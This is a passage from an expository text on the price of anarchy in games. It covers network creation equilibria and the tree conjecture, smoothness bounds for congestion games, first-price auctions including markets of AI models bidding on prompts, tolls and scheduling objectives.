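For larger α, the same idea needs several rounds. Suppose every player has more than Y players within k steps, and take a player u who has at most half of all players within 4k + 1 steps. Among the players exactly 4k + 1 steps from u, pick centres one at a time, each more than 2k steps from all earlier ones, until no more fit. Everyone further out has a shortest path to u that passes within 2k steps of some centre, so we can divide these distant players among the centres. A link from u to a centre would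 bring each of that centre's players at least 2k steps closer. At an equilibrium, a centre therefore has at most α/(2k) players. There are at least n/2 distant players, so there are at least kn/α centres. The k-step neighbourhoods of the centres do not overlap, and they all lie within 5k + 1 steps of u. So u has more than

Y · kn/α

players within 5k + 1 steps.

When α is about n, each round makes the radius k about five times as large and multiplies the number of players within it by about k, so the number of players grows by a factor of about 5, then 25, then 125. After j rounds it is about 5^(j²/2), which cannot exceed n, so there are at most about √(2 log₅ n) rounds. The process stops when some player has more than half of all players within k steps. Everyone else is then within 2k + 2α/n steps of that player, because anyone further away would gain by buying a link to that player. The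 price of anarchy is therefore at most 2^O(√log n), which grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n.

If α is at most n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, a similar argument shows that the neighbourhood grows by a factor of at least n^ε each time the radius roughly triples. About 1/ε rounds are then enough, and the ratio is at most 4.667 · 3^⌈1/ε⌉ + 8. This bound does not depend on n, but it can be large. It is 50 for ε = 1/2 and about 276,000 for ε = 1/10.

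### The tree conjecture

Distances are easier to bound if the equilibrium network is a tree. Every tree has a central player c whose removal would leave branches of at most n/2 players each. A player d steps from c could buy a link to c and come d − 1 steps closer to everyone outside its own branch, which is at least n/2 players. So d − 1 is at most 2α/n, and Dist(c) is at most (n − 1)(1 + 2α/n). With v0 = c, the summed bound becomes

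C(s) ≤ 4α(n − 1) + (2n − 1)(n − 1),

which is less than four times the cost of a star. Fabrikant and co-authors had proved a factor of 5 for trees, the figure that later papers quote. They also found equilibria with ratios approaching 3.

They conjectured that every equilibrium is a tree once α exceeds some constant, excluding those that can break down through moves that leave the mover no worse off. That would have made the price of anarchy constant for all α. Albers and colleagues disproved it by using finite affine planes to build equilibria that contain cycles for α up to the order of √n. Later examples with cycles reach α = n − 3. The revised conjecture is that all equilibria are trees for α > n.

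Albers and colleagues proved that every equilibrium is a tree for α ≥ 12n log n. Other researchers then lowered the threshold to 273n, 65n, 17n, 4n − 13 and 3n − 3. Most recently, Dippel and Vetta (2023) proved the conjecture for α > 2n in *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture*, leaving only values of α between n and 2n open.

One step in these proofs adds the conditions of just two players. Suppose player v buys two links on a shortest cycle of the network, and let u be the buyer of a link on the opposite side of the cycle. Player u could replace that link with one to v and reach everyone through v. Player v could replace both of its links with a single link to u. Neither player gains by doing so, which means that

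Dist(u) ≤ Dist(v) + n − 1,

Dist(v) ≤ Dist(u) + n − 1 − α.

The distances cancel again, but this time that helps, because it leaves α ≤ 2(n − 1). If the link price α is higher than 2(n − 1), each player on a shortest cycle must buy exactly one of the cycle's links.

A second count shows that the cycle must be long. On a shortest cycle with L links, at least one player owns a cycle link that it needs for reaching no more than half of all players. Without that link, the player could go round the cycle the other way, which adds at most L − 2 steps to each of those trips. Since the player keeps the link in equilibrium, α is at most (L − 2)n/2, so for α > 2n every cycle has at least seven links. Dippel and Vetta use further deviations to rule out these longer cycles.

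The price of anarchy can be constant even if some equilibria are not trees. Àlvarez and Messegué (2018), in *On the Constant Price of Anarchy Conjecture*, proved that for α > (1 + ε)n, every equilibrium network whose diameter (the largest distance between two players) exceeds a certain constant is a tree. If the network is a tree, the bound for trees applies. Otherwise its diameter is at most that constant, and the ratio of its social cost to the optimum is at most the diameter plus 1. Their proof counts links inside a part of the network that has cycles and stays connected if any one player is removed. If this part has a diameter of at least 37, its players buy on average at least 1 + 1/221 of its links each. But that average must approach 1 as the diameter of the part grows, so the diameter cannot be very large.

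| Link price α | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | At most 4/3 |
| 2 to (n/2)^(1/3) | At most 4 |
| (n/2)^(1/3) to (n/2)^(1/2) | At most 6 |
| Up to n^(1−ε) | At most a constant that depends on ε |
| n^(1−ε) to (1 + ε)n | At most 2^O(√log n) |
| Above (1 + ε)n | At most a constant that depends on ε |
| Above 2n | At most 4, and all equilibria are trees |
| Above 12n log n | Below 1.5 |

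The gap in the middle covers link prices comparable to the benefit of being one step closer to everyone. Demaine and colleagues conjectured that the ratio is constant there too, and nobody has found a family of equilibria whose ratio grows with n.

### When players cannot buy the link they want

All of these bounds rely on each player's freedom to buy a link to anyone. In a variant of the game, both ends must agree to a link and each pays α for it. Demaine and colleagues proved that the worst ratio is then of order √α for α up to n, and n/√α beyond that. Their example is a central player with long arms. Suppose there are 1,000 arms of ten players each, and α = 201. Nobody can drop a link without being cut off from other players. If two players consider a new link, the one nearer the centre would come closer only to the ten players in the other's arm, by at most 20 steps each. That player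 refuses because the link would save at most 200 and cost 201. The network costs more than five times as much as a star. In the original game, a player at the end of an arm would buy a link to the centre without needing its consent, and come nine steps closer to almost 10,000 players.

Players also lose the freedom to buy any link if some pairs cannot connect directly, for example because of geography. *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games* (Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2009) shows that the price of anarchy can then grow as a power of n for many values of α. It also cites a result that strong equilibria of the original game have at most twice the optimal social cost, so Nash equilibria can exceed that bound only if players cannot coordinate.

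### The maximum-distance version

Demaine and colleagues' 2012 paper introduced a maximum-distance version of the game, for players who care most about their worst connection. Player v's cost is α for each link plus v's distance to the furthest player. The growth argument again gives an upper bound of 2^O(√log n), and Demaine and colleagues thought a constant bound might be possible.

In September 2026, Schlegel showed in *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* that no constant bound on the price of anarchy holds. At α = 1, there is a sequence of ever larger games in which the price of anarchy is at least 2^(√log₂ n − O(log log n)). Combined with the upper bound, this means the price of anarchy is 2^Θ(√log n) along the sequence. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found all the original results and proofs in the paper, and Schlegel verified them.

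The construction starts from graphs that Lavrov, Loh and Messegué described in 2017. Their nodes are words of k symbols in which no two neighbouring symbols are equal. One kind of move between words changes the last symbol. The other takes the longest ending that alternates between two symbols and swaps those symbols, so that PQRQR becomes PRQRQ. For example, getting from AB to CD takes three moves, AB → AC → CA → CD. Any word can reach any other in at most 2^k − 1 moves, and words with no symbols in common are exactly that far apart.

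To turn this graph into an equilibrium, we make two copies of every word, with one player for each copy. Whenever a single move connects two words, we connect the first copy of each to the second copy of the other and put an extra player in the middle of each connection. These middle players buy both of their links, and the word players buy nothing. A path between two words in the same copy must use an even number of moves, so two such words with no symbols in common are now 2^k moves apart. The middle players double this distance to R = 2^(k+1). Every player of either kind has someone exactly R steps away and nobody further.

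The proof that nobody gains by deviating depends on a very large alphabet. If a player links to at most R others, there is always another player whose word shares no symbols with the words of those others and who is still far away. A word player has cost R. If it buys one or more links, someone remains at least R − 1 steps away, so its cost is at least R. A middle player has cost R + 2. With only one link, someone would be at least R + 1 steps away, and with two or more, someone would be at least R steps away, so its cost cannot fall below R + 2.

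A star costs 3n − 2 at this price, so the ratio exceeds R/3. The loss grows slowly in practice, because the number of players increases much faster than R:

| Word length k | Largest distance R | Symbols in the alphabet | Players | Cost relative to a star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 39 | 59,280 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 105 | About 120 million | 6.0 |
| 4 | 32 | 267 | About 1.3 trillion | 11.3 |

At α = 1, a word player is indifferent to buying one link to any word player in the other copy, because the link costs 1 and reduces the player's largest distance from R to R − 1. At any lower price the player would gain from buying the link, so the profile would no longer be an equilibrium. At higher prices, the proof no longer rules out that a middle player gains by buying only one link. Schlegel leaves open which other prices allow an unbounded ratio. The ratio is bounded when α is at least 19,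 where earlier work shows that all equilibria are trees and the ratio is at most 3, and when α is below a fixed negative power of n.

For the original game, the corresponding question is whether the ratio can grow when α is a constant multiple of n. Dividing all costs by n turns the link price into a constant and the sum of distances into an average, so the link prices in the two versions are comparable, but the equilibrium conditions still differ. One distant player is enough to make a new link worthless to someone who cares only about the largest distance, while someone who cares about the average would still gain from being closer to everyone else. Schlegel notes that this construction and related ones do not yield equilibria of the original game, so its price of anarchy may still be constant for every α.

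## When the sum gives the exact answer and when it is loose

In network formation, smoothness gives no bound, although the pure equilibria are fairly good. In affine congestion games, the smoothness bound of 5/2 is exactly the worst case. In many other games, the sum gives a valid bound, but no pure equilibrium is that bad. Comparing different kinds of equilibrium often reveals this gap before anyone has found the exact worst case.

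### Tight classes

Roughgarden calls a class of games tight if the best smoothness bound for the class equals the true worst case for pure equilibria:

sup (price of anarchy for pure equilibria) = inf λ/(1 − μ).

The supremum is over all games in the class that have a pure equilibrium, and the infimum is over all pairs (λ, μ) for which every game in the class is (λ, μ)-smooth. The three-line proof shows that the left-hand side is never larger than the right. For payoff games, the fraction is λ/(1 + μ), and the infimum and supremum swap places.

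In a tight class, no proof can improve the worst-case bound for pure equilibria, even if it uses equilibrium conditions that the sum leaves out. The smoothness bound also covers mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, so their worst case is the same as for pure equilibria. Vetta's games in which firms open shops form a tight class, because the two-town example has a pure equilibrium with exactly half the optimal welfare.

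### Why congestion games are tight

Roughgarden proved that the class of congestion games with cost functions from any fixed set is tight, as long as the functions are nonnegative and never fall as more players use a resource. The class has to include every number of players and every choice of strategy sets. Its worst case may be infinite, for example if a resource has zero cost for one user but a positive cost for two.

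The proof starts by looking at one resource at a time. If it has cost function c, x users in s and x* users in s*, the smoothness inequality holds whenever

c(x + 1) · x* ≤ λ · c(x*) · x* + μ · c(x) · x.

Each choice of c, x and x* gives a linear inequality that the pair (λ, μ) must satisfy. The best pair that satisfies them all usually makes two of them hold with equality. Roughgarden uses the cost functions and loads from those two inequalities to build a game that attains the bound.

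Take quadratic costs, c(x) = x². The corner is where x* = 1 and x is either 2 or 3:

9 = λ + 8μ and 16 = λ + 27μ.

These give μ = 7/19 and λ = 115/19, so the bound is 115/12, or about 9.58. Now take the two loads separately. If each player uses two resources with two users each, its cost is 2 · 4 = 8, and switching to one other such resource would cost 9, so staying is better by 1. The optimum costs 1, so the ratio is 8. If each player uses three resources with three users each, its cost is 27 and the ratio would be 27, but switching to one other such resource would cost only 16, so every player would switch and this is not an equilibrium.

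The game has four players and two cycles, A and B, of four resources each. In the bad equilibrium, player i uses two consecutive resources of cycle A and three of cycle B, starting from number i in both. In the optimum, player i uses only the resource just before number i in each cycle. If both cycles had the same cost function, a player who switched alone to their optimal resources would save 11 on cycle B and lose 1 on cycle A. Multiplying the costs on cycle A by 11 therefore makes players exactly indifferent.

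| | Cost with x users | Cost per player in the bad equilibrium | Cost after switching alone | Cost per player in the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle A | 11x² | 2 · 44 = 88 | 99 | 11 |
| Cycle B | x² | 3 · 9 = 27 | 16 | 1 |
| Both | | 115 | 115 | 12 |

The same construction with c(x) = x gives Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's three-player game, which has a ratio of 5/2. For some very steep costs, such as factorials, there may be no corner, in which case a game with a single cycle attains the bound.

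The theorem also covers costs outside the usual affine class. Piliouras and colleagues describe a machine that takes 1 second for the first job and 2 seconds for each later one, because it needs 1 second of set-up time between jobs. It takes 2x − 1 seconds for x jobs, so the constant term is negative and the 5/2 bound does not apply. The corner is at λ = 13/5 and μ = 2/5, which gives a worst-case ratio of exactly 13/3 for games built from such machines. This ratio grows without limit as the set-up time increases.

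### Identical players on parallel links

A class can stop being tight if we restrict the players' strategies. When n identical players each choose one of several parallel links with affine costs, the worst ratio for pure equilibria is 4/3. The game with a narrow road and a two-hour wide road attains this ratio, because the players spend a total of 4 hours at the worst equilibrium and 3 hours at the optimum.

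Mixed equilibria can be worse. Suppose n players choose among n links, and each link takes as many hours as it has users. If every player picks a link uniformly at random, each expects to share it with (n − 1)/n others and needs 2 − 1/n hours on average. No link is better than another, so this is an equilibrium. In the optimum, each player has their own link and needs 1 hour. The ratio is therefore 1.9 with ten players and approaches 2 as n grows. Every smoothness bound also holds for mixed equilibria, so no smoothness proof for this class can give a bound below 2.

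A proof of 4/3 therefore has to use a property that only pure equilibria have. One way is to choose the optimal profile s* after seeing the equilibrium s. The players are identical, so we can reassign the links of s* among them without changing its cost. We can then choose the assignment in which the fewest players have to move from their links in s.

Write x and y for the number of players on a link in s and s*. On an overloaded link, where x > y, nobody arrives, and the y players who stay pay c(x) each. On any other link, all x players stay, and if y > x, another y − x players could join. Each of them would pay c(x + 1) if they moved alone, which is at most c(y) because the link has room for at least one more. The mixed sum is therefore at most

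Σ_{overloaded} y · c(x) + Σ_{other links} y · c(y).

The bound no longer includes the extra user, as when we treated traffic as a continuous flow. For affine costs, y · c(x) ≤ y · c(y) + (1/4) x · c(x), so the sum is at most C(s*) + C(s)/4, and the ratio C(s)/C(s*) is at most 4/3.

This is still a sum over players, but each player's deviation now depends on what the other players do in s. In the mixed equilibrium above, players don't know in advance which links will be overloaded, so they can't commit to moving to one with spare capacity.

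*Price of Anarchy in Paving Matroid Congestion Games* (Hao and Michini, 2023) generalizes this idea by matching the surplus players on overloaded resources with the free places on underloaded ones. If each user's cost on an overloaded resource is at most α times the cost one more player would face on the matching underloaded resource, the 4/3 bound becomes (4/3)α. On parallel links, α is 1.

Other proofs of 4/3 use Rosenthal's potential. If n_e players use link e, that link adds c_e(1) + c_e(2) + ... + c_e(n_e) to the potential, which therefore has n terms, one per player. At a pure equilibrium, no player can lower their cost by switching links, so c_e(n_e) on any used link e is at most c_f(n_f + 1) on any other link f. Since costs never fall as a link fills, the n terms are the smallest available, and every pure equilibrium minimises the potential. In *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent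 Paths* (2008), Fotakis also cites a result that all these equilibria are strong. The proof also needs the simple structure of parallel links, because in general affine congestion games a minimiser of the potential can cost up to 1.577 times the optimum.

Fotakis extended the 4/3 bound to extension-parallel networks, where every route has a road that no other route uses. The table, taken mostly from Hao and Michini's summary of the field, shows how other restrictions change the worst case for affine costs. *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (2017) also gives the result for network routes.

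| Players' options | Worst ratio for pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 5/2 |
| The same routes in any network | Approaches 5/2 |
| One resource each, with different options for different players | Approaches 5/2 |
| One resource each, with the same options | 4/3 |
| The same routes in an extension-parallel network | 4/3 |
| The same routes in a series-parallel network | Between 27/19 (about 1.42) and 2 |
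| Any k resources from a common set | At most 1.4131 |
| As above, but with some combinations forbidden (paving matroids) | Between 13/9 (about 1.44) and 17/7 (about 2.43) |

The worst-case ratio falls to 4/3 when players are identical and each chooses a single resource, but either condition alone still allows ratios near 5/2. If players have different options, reassigning the resources used in the optimum might give a player one it cannot use. If players choose several resources, a player on an overloaded resource may already be using the underloaded one, so it has nothing to gain by moving there.

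### A test for what a proof can achieve

Smoothness cannot prove 4/3 for a reason that applies to any game and any method of proof. If an argument covers a set of equilibria, its bound has to hold for the worst of them. So if even one equilibrium in the set, such as a mixed or coarse correlated one, has a worse ratio than every equilibrium in a smaller set inside it, no argument that covers the larger set can prove the smaller set's bound.

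The test can't show that a smoothness proof exists, because a smoothness bound must also hold for distributions in which the players' total regret is zero or less, even if some players have positive regret. These distributions can be worse than any coarse correlated equilibrium, as in the example of two jobs on two machines.

### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction for one item, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder who values the item at v and wins with a bid of b gets a payoff of v − b, and the others get 0. Welfare, the sum of these payoffs and the seller's revenue, equals the winner's value.

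Each bidder knows its own value but only the probability distribution of the others' values. A strategy is a rule for turning a value into a bid. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, no bidder can raise its expected payoff by bidding differently, whatever its value.

Bidding one's full value would guarantee a payoff of 0, so bidders bid less. If all values come independently from the same distribution, everyone uses the same bidding rule and the bidder with the highest value wins. Otherwise, someone with a lower value can win. In an example from Jin and Lu's *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022), Alice always values the item at 1, and Bob's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At equilibrium, Bob bids 2/3 when his value is 3/4, and wins with that bid 55% of the time. Overall, the equilibrium loses about 4% of the optimal welfare.

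To bound the loss in general, suppose a bidder with value v ignores its equilibrium strategy and bids a random fraction of v. It draws its bid b from the interval between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − b). If the highest bid at equilibrium was p, the deviating bidder wins whenever b exceeds p, so its expected payoff is at least

∫ (v − b) · 1/(v − b) db = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

where the integral runs from p to (1 − 1/e)v. The density cancels the payoff from winning. If p is above the whole interval, the bidder might never win, but its payoff of 0 is still more than the right-hand side, which is then negative.

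The deviation never produces a negative payoff. We can therefore use this bound for the bidder with the highest value and 0 for everyone else, although the bidders themselves don't know who has the highest value. Adding over bidders gives

Σ_i (payoff of bidder i after deviating alone) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · (highest value) − p.

At equilibrium, the bidders' payoffs are at least this high on average. Adding the seller's revenue p to both sides shows that welfare is at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2017) presents the argument with the simpler deviation of bidding v/2, which guarantees half the optimum. It credits the 63% bound to earlier work by Syrgkanis and Tardos.

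The proof does not require values to be independent, so the guarantee also holds for correlated values, as Roughgarden and colleagues point out. They cite an example with correlated values in which the guarantee is exact. By the test above, any proof of a better bound for independent values would have to use their independence.

The gap is even wider when everyone knows all the values. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, proved that in this case a bidder with the highest value always wins in every correlated equilibrium, so no welfare is lost. But coarse correlated equilibria can yield as little as 63% of the optimal welfare.

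For example, suppose the item is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob. With probability 1/e, a mediator tells both to bid 0, and Bob wins the tie. Otherwise the mediator tells both to submit the same positive bid, and Alice wins the tie. Overall, the common bid is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)), for x up to 1 − 1/e. Alice's average payoff is 1/e. If she committed to a fixed positive bid x in this range, she would win with probability 1/(e(1 − x)) and keep 1 − x, so her average payoff would still be 1/e. Bob cannot gain by winning something worthless to him. This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium with welfare 1 − 1/e. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because when the mediator tells Alice to bid 0, she could bid slightly more and win.

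Bob often bids more than the item is worth to him, which is safe only because he loses those ties. Feldman and colleagues show that if bidders never bid above their values, the worst case for coarse correlated equilibria improves to about 81%. When several items are sold in simultaneous first-price auctions, however, the 63% bound is exact for a broad class of preferences over sets of items, even for mixed Nash equilibria.

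### The exact bound for independent values

In 2018, Hoy, Taggart and Wang used independence to raise the guarantee to about 74.3% of the optimal welfare. The worst example known then had about 86.9%. Jin and Lu later proved that the best possible guarantee is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%.

Equilibrium strategies rarely have a formula, so they work with the distributions of bids instead. Let B_k(b) be the probability that bidder k bids at most b. If values are independent, so are the bids, and bidder i wins with a bid of b with probability equal to the product of B_k(b) over all rivals k. (Ties matter only at the lowest bid, which Jin and Lu treat separately.) Bidder i chooses b to maximise (v − b) times this product. Setting the derivative to zero gives

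v = b + 1 / Σ_{k≠i} (B_k′(b)/B_k(b)).

The bid distributions therefore determine the value behind each bid. One can choose bid distributions and work out the values, instead of choosing values and then trying to find an equilibrium. This works as long as higher bids correspond to higher values.

Jin and Lu then simplify an arbitrary equilibrium in steps that never improve its ratio. They first rearrange the bidders so that the same one has the highest value at every bid level. Next, they make that bidder's value constant and replace its rivals with many weak bidders. Each weak bidder hardly affects the auction, but together they win often enough to matter. This leaves only one function to choose, and a differential equation determines the worst choice.

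We can check the result directly. Let the strong bidder's value be 1, and describe each bid by a number t between 1 and 2, with b = 1 − t²e^(2−2t). In the limit of many weak bidders, the worst equilibrium has these properties:

- The strong bidder bids at most b with probability t²/4.
- The highest weak bid is at most b with probability 4/(e²(1 − b)).
- A weak bidder who bids b has a value of 1 − te^(2−2t).

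The strong bidder's expected payoff is 4/e² for every bid in the range, so it is willing to randomise. It bids 0 a quarter of the time. When a weak bidder wins with a bid of b, the welfare loss is te^(2−2t). Multiplying this by the probability that the strong bidder bids less, and averaging over the highest weak bid, gives an expected loss of

∫ 2(t − 1)/e² dt = 1/e²,

with t running from 1 to 2.

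This proof is less general than the sum argument. Jin and Lu's formula for the winning probability requires independent values, whereas the random-fraction deviation works for any joint distribution of values.

### Auctions among AI agents

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies these bounds to markets in which AI models bid to answer a user's prompt. A model's value is its expected reward for the answer minus its running cost. These values are usually correlated, because a hard prompt is hard for most models, so in general only the 63% bound applies. Trivedi and colleagues note that the worst-case bounds are exact even for the best equilibrium, as *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) showed.

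They get better guarantees from assumptions about the market. Suppose at least two models always have values of at least F, which is a fraction α of the average highest value. Competition then keeps the winning bid at F or above. A bidder can now deviate by bidding F plus a random fraction of the rest of its value, so the sum loses only 1/e of the welfare above F. The guarantee rises to

1 − 1/e + α/e,

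which is about 82% for α = 1/2. If strong competition is only usual, more competitors are needed. For example, suppose that 90% of the time, at least m models have values of at least 90% of the average highest value. The guarantee is still about 63% for m = 2, but it is 74% for m = 4 and 84% for m = 16.

The second assumption is that values are almost independent once everyone has seen the prompt. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the guarantee then approaches 1 − 1/e² as the remaining dependence disappears. For a fixed number of bidders, small departures from independence cause only a small additional loss, but the theorem gives no formula for the size of that loss.

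They also simulated auctions with 110 language models, using recorded answers to more than 30,000 prompts. The auction reached 99.2% of the optimal welfare at a typical equilibrium and 98.8% at one the researchers had steered towards low welfare. Sending each type of prompt to the model that was best on average for that type reached 89.4%. The guarantee for this market, based on competition between the strongest models, was 79.9%. The simulations used estimated values and approximate equilibria, so they do not rule out worse outcomes.

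Smaller markets lost more when one model had no close rival. With one strong general-purpose model and three weaker ones, the loss was 5.1% at the low-welfare equilibrium. In a similar market with two general-purpose models and two weaker ones, it was 0.8%.

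## When the social objective is not the sum of payoffs

In a first-price auction, welfare is more than the sum of the bidders' payoffs because it also includes the seller's revenue. The summation argument still works in that case, but it can fail when the social objective differs from the sum of payoffs in other ways. The argument's first line replaces the social cost C(s) with the sum of the players' costs. If C(s) measures something else, this step may be very loose or even false.

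For costs, the first line of the proof still works if C(s) ≤ Σ_i C_i(s), because the rest of the proof bounds the players' total cost from above and therefore bounds C(s) too. For payoffs, welfare must instead be at least the sum of the payoffs, as in valid utility games.

The two-road game shows what goes wrong in the other direction. Suppose a subsidy pays drivers back 90% of the value of their travel time. Their preferences between the roads don't change, so both taking the narrow road is still an equilibrium, with a total travel time of 4 hours against an optimum of 3. But the mixed sum Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i) falls to a tenth of its previous value and never exceeds 0.4 hours. With λ = 2/15 and μ = 0, the usual formula would falsely imply that total travel time in every equilibrium is at most 2/15 of the optimum. The error is in the first line of the argument, which equates the social cost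 with the sum of the drivers' own costs, when the social cost here is 4 hours and the sum is only 0.4.

### Tolls

Drivers who pay tolls minimise delay plus toll, but the social cost includes only the delay, because someone else receives the toll money. The drivers' costs therefore add up to more than the social cost. The bound is still valid, but it can be much too weak.

Suppose every driver pays a toll equal to their own delay. Each driver's cost doubles, but the equilibria stay the same, and the worst ratio for affine congestion games is still 5/2. The mixed sum doubles too, and the best smoothness constants become λ = 22/5 and μ = 2/5, which give a bound of 22/3, or about 7.3. The bound is looser because the argument replaces C(s) with a sum twice as large. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) proves that if the players' costs add up to more than the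 social cost in every profile of a game, the best smoothness bound is strictly higher than the game's price of anarchy for pure equilibria. In such a game, scaling the players' costs down a little always improves the bound without changing any equilibrium.

Their remedy is to compare the mixed sum with the players' current costs. A game is (λ, μ)-generalised smooth if, for every two profiles s and s*,

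Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_-i) − Σ_i C_i(s) + C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

At an equilibrium the first sum is at least as large as the second, so the left-hand side is at least C(s), and the ratio is again at most λ/(1 − μ). The proof never compares C(s) with the sum of the players' costs, so it also works for subsidies. If the two are equal, the condition reduces to ordinary smoothness. Rearranged, it is Nadav and Roughgarden's inequality, with tolls now included in the regret:

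C(s) ≤ r · C(s*) + z · (total regret in s),

where r is again the bound on the ratio and z is a positive multiplier. The bound therefore still covers coarse correlated equilibria.

On the two roads, a toll worth half an hour on the narrow road removes the bad equilibrium, because a driver sharing that road would now rather switch. Let s* put driver 1 on the narrow road and driver 2 on the wide one. With r = 11/9 and z = 2/3, the inequality holds for every profile:

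| s (driver 1, driver 2) | Total delay | Total regret, with tolls | 3r + z · regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrow, narrow | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| narrow, wide | 3 | 0 | 3.67 |
| wide, narrow | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| wide, wide | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

The bound is therefore 11/9, or about 1.22. Ordinary smoothness cannot give a bound below 4/3, which is trivial here because no profile has a delay of more than 4 hours. Both pure equilibria are optimal, but no argument that also covers mixed equilibria can prove a ratio of 1. If each driver tosses a coin, neither can gain by switching, and the expected delay is 3.5 hours, or 7/6 of the optimum.

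### A linear program for the exact ratio

Generalised smoothness can be loose for a single game, but it is exact for large classes of resource-allocation games. In these games, a resource with x users adds C(x) to the social cost, and each user's own cost is F(x). For a road with delay c(x), C(x) is x · c(x) and F(x) is c(x) plus the toll.

Suppose a resource has x users in s and y users in s*, and z players use it in both. Those z players would not raise its load by switching to s*_i, while each of the other y − z would. The generalised condition therefore holds if every resource satisfies

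C(y) − ρ · C(x) + ν · [(x − z)F(x) − (y − z)F(x + 1)] ≥ 0,

where ρ = (1 − μ)/λ and ν = 1/λ. The linear program looks for the largest ρ for which some ν ≥ 0 satisfies all these inequalities. The worst ratio in the class is then exactly 1/ρ.

The program has only two unknowns. For affine delays without tolls, only the delays x and 1 need to be checked, because every other delay is a combination of the two. Checking every pair of profiles would take exponentially many inequalities, but Chandan and colleagues show that only extreme values of z matter, so the number for each basic delay grows only with the square of the number of players. To prove that the bound is exact, they build a game from two cycles of resources, much as Roughgarden did without tolls. Keeping track of z matters for small games. For two players and affine delays, the program gives the correct ratio of 2, while an earlier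 program without z gives 2.5.

We can work out one case by hand. Let every road with delay ax + b charge a fixed toll of (√3/2)a, about 87% of the delay that one more driver causes each other driver. Set ρ = 2√3 − 3 and ν = 4 − 2√3. For a = 1, b = 0 and z = 0, the constraint becomes

νxy + y ≤ y² + ρx + (2 − √3)²x².

This is the same whole-number inequality that gave the price of stability of 1.577, with its terms rearranged. Positive values of z and constant delays only make the constraint easier to satisfy. The ratio is therefore at most 1/ρ = 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.155, compared with 2.5 without tolls.

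Chandan and colleagues computed the ratios for several kinds of toll with up to 100 players:

| Delays | No tolls | Marginal-cost tolls | Best fixed tolls | Best tolls that vary with load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| Quadratic | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 |
| Cubic | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.55 |

A marginal-cost toll charges drivers for the delay they cause others. When traffic is a continuous flow, such tolls lead to the optimum. With individual drivers, they create the same incentives as altruism, so the affine ratio is again 3. To find the best varying tolls, the values F(1), ..., F(n) become unknowns in the program. The program remains linear because ν can be absorbed into F.

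### The longest completion time

Society may care most about the player who waits longest. Suppose jobs choose between equally fast machines, and each job finishes when its machine has processed everything on it. The social cost is the longest completion time, which is the load of the fullest machine. Mansour, Adiv and colleagues (2006), in *Price of Anarchy*, give an example with two machines and jobs of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1:

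| | First machine | Second machine | Average completion time | Longest completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Optimum | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 | 3 |

At the equilibrium, a large job would still finish at 4 if it moved, and a small job would finish at 5 instead of 2. The completion times add up to 12 in both rows, so a bound on their sum gives no information about the difference in the last column.

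The longest completion time never exceeds the sum of the completion times, so the first line of the proof still holds, but the inequality is too loose. With n jobs of size 1 on n machines, the optimum has a longest time of 1, but its completion times add up to n. The best smoothness bound is then at least n, although every pure equilibrium gives each job its own machine and is therefore optimal.

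The exact bound for pure equilibria on m identical machines is 2 − 2/(m + 1). Gairing, Lücking and colleagues (2005), in *Structure and complexity of extreme Nash equilibria*, trace it to earlier work on scheduling by local improvements. The proof considers a single job and its possible moves to every other machine, an approach that Serna (2026), in *Efficiency of Nash Equilibria*, uses to get a bound of 2. Let L be the load of the fullest machine and w the size of a job on it. The job does not want to move, so L ≤ L_k + w for every other machine k. Adding these m − 1 inequalities, and L to both sides, gives

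mL ≤ (total size of all jobs) + (m − 1)w.

Let T be the optimal longest time. The total size is at most mT, and w is at most T, so L is less than 2T. To get the exact bound, let w be the size of the smallest job on the fullest machine. If that machine has at least two jobs, w is at most L/2, and rearranging gives L ≤ 2m/(m + 1) · T. If it has only one, L = w ≤ T. The bound on L/T is 4/3 for two machines, which the four jobs above attain, and about 1.82 for ten.

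This argument does not extend to players who randomise. If m jobs of size 1 each choose one of m machines at random, every machine has an expected load of 1, but some machine is usually much fuller. Mansour and colleagues show that the expected longest time grows like ln m/ln ln m. With a million jobs and a million machines, the expected longest time is almost 9. Equilibrium conditions limit each job's expected time, but the expected maximum can be far above the largest expected value. If machines have different speeds, even pure equilibria can have ratios of this order.

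When machines suit different jobs, there may be no bound, as *Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines* (2017) illustrates with two jobs. Suppose job 1 needs 100 hours on machine A and 1 on machine B, and job 2 the reverse. If each is on the wrong machine, both take 100 hours, and either would take 101 if it moved alone. Swapping would cut both times to 1. The ratio of equilibrium to optimum is therefore 100 for both the sum and the maximum of the times.

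### Norms between the sum and the maximum

The order in which machines process jobs can change these incentives. If each machine runs its shortest job first, job 1 could move to machine B, go ahead of job 2 and finish in 1 hour. Cohen, Dürr and Nguyen (2012), in *Smooth Inequalities and Equilibrium Inefficiency in Scheduling Games*, studied such rules for a family of objectives called k-norms:

(Σ_j C_j(s)^k)^(1/k).

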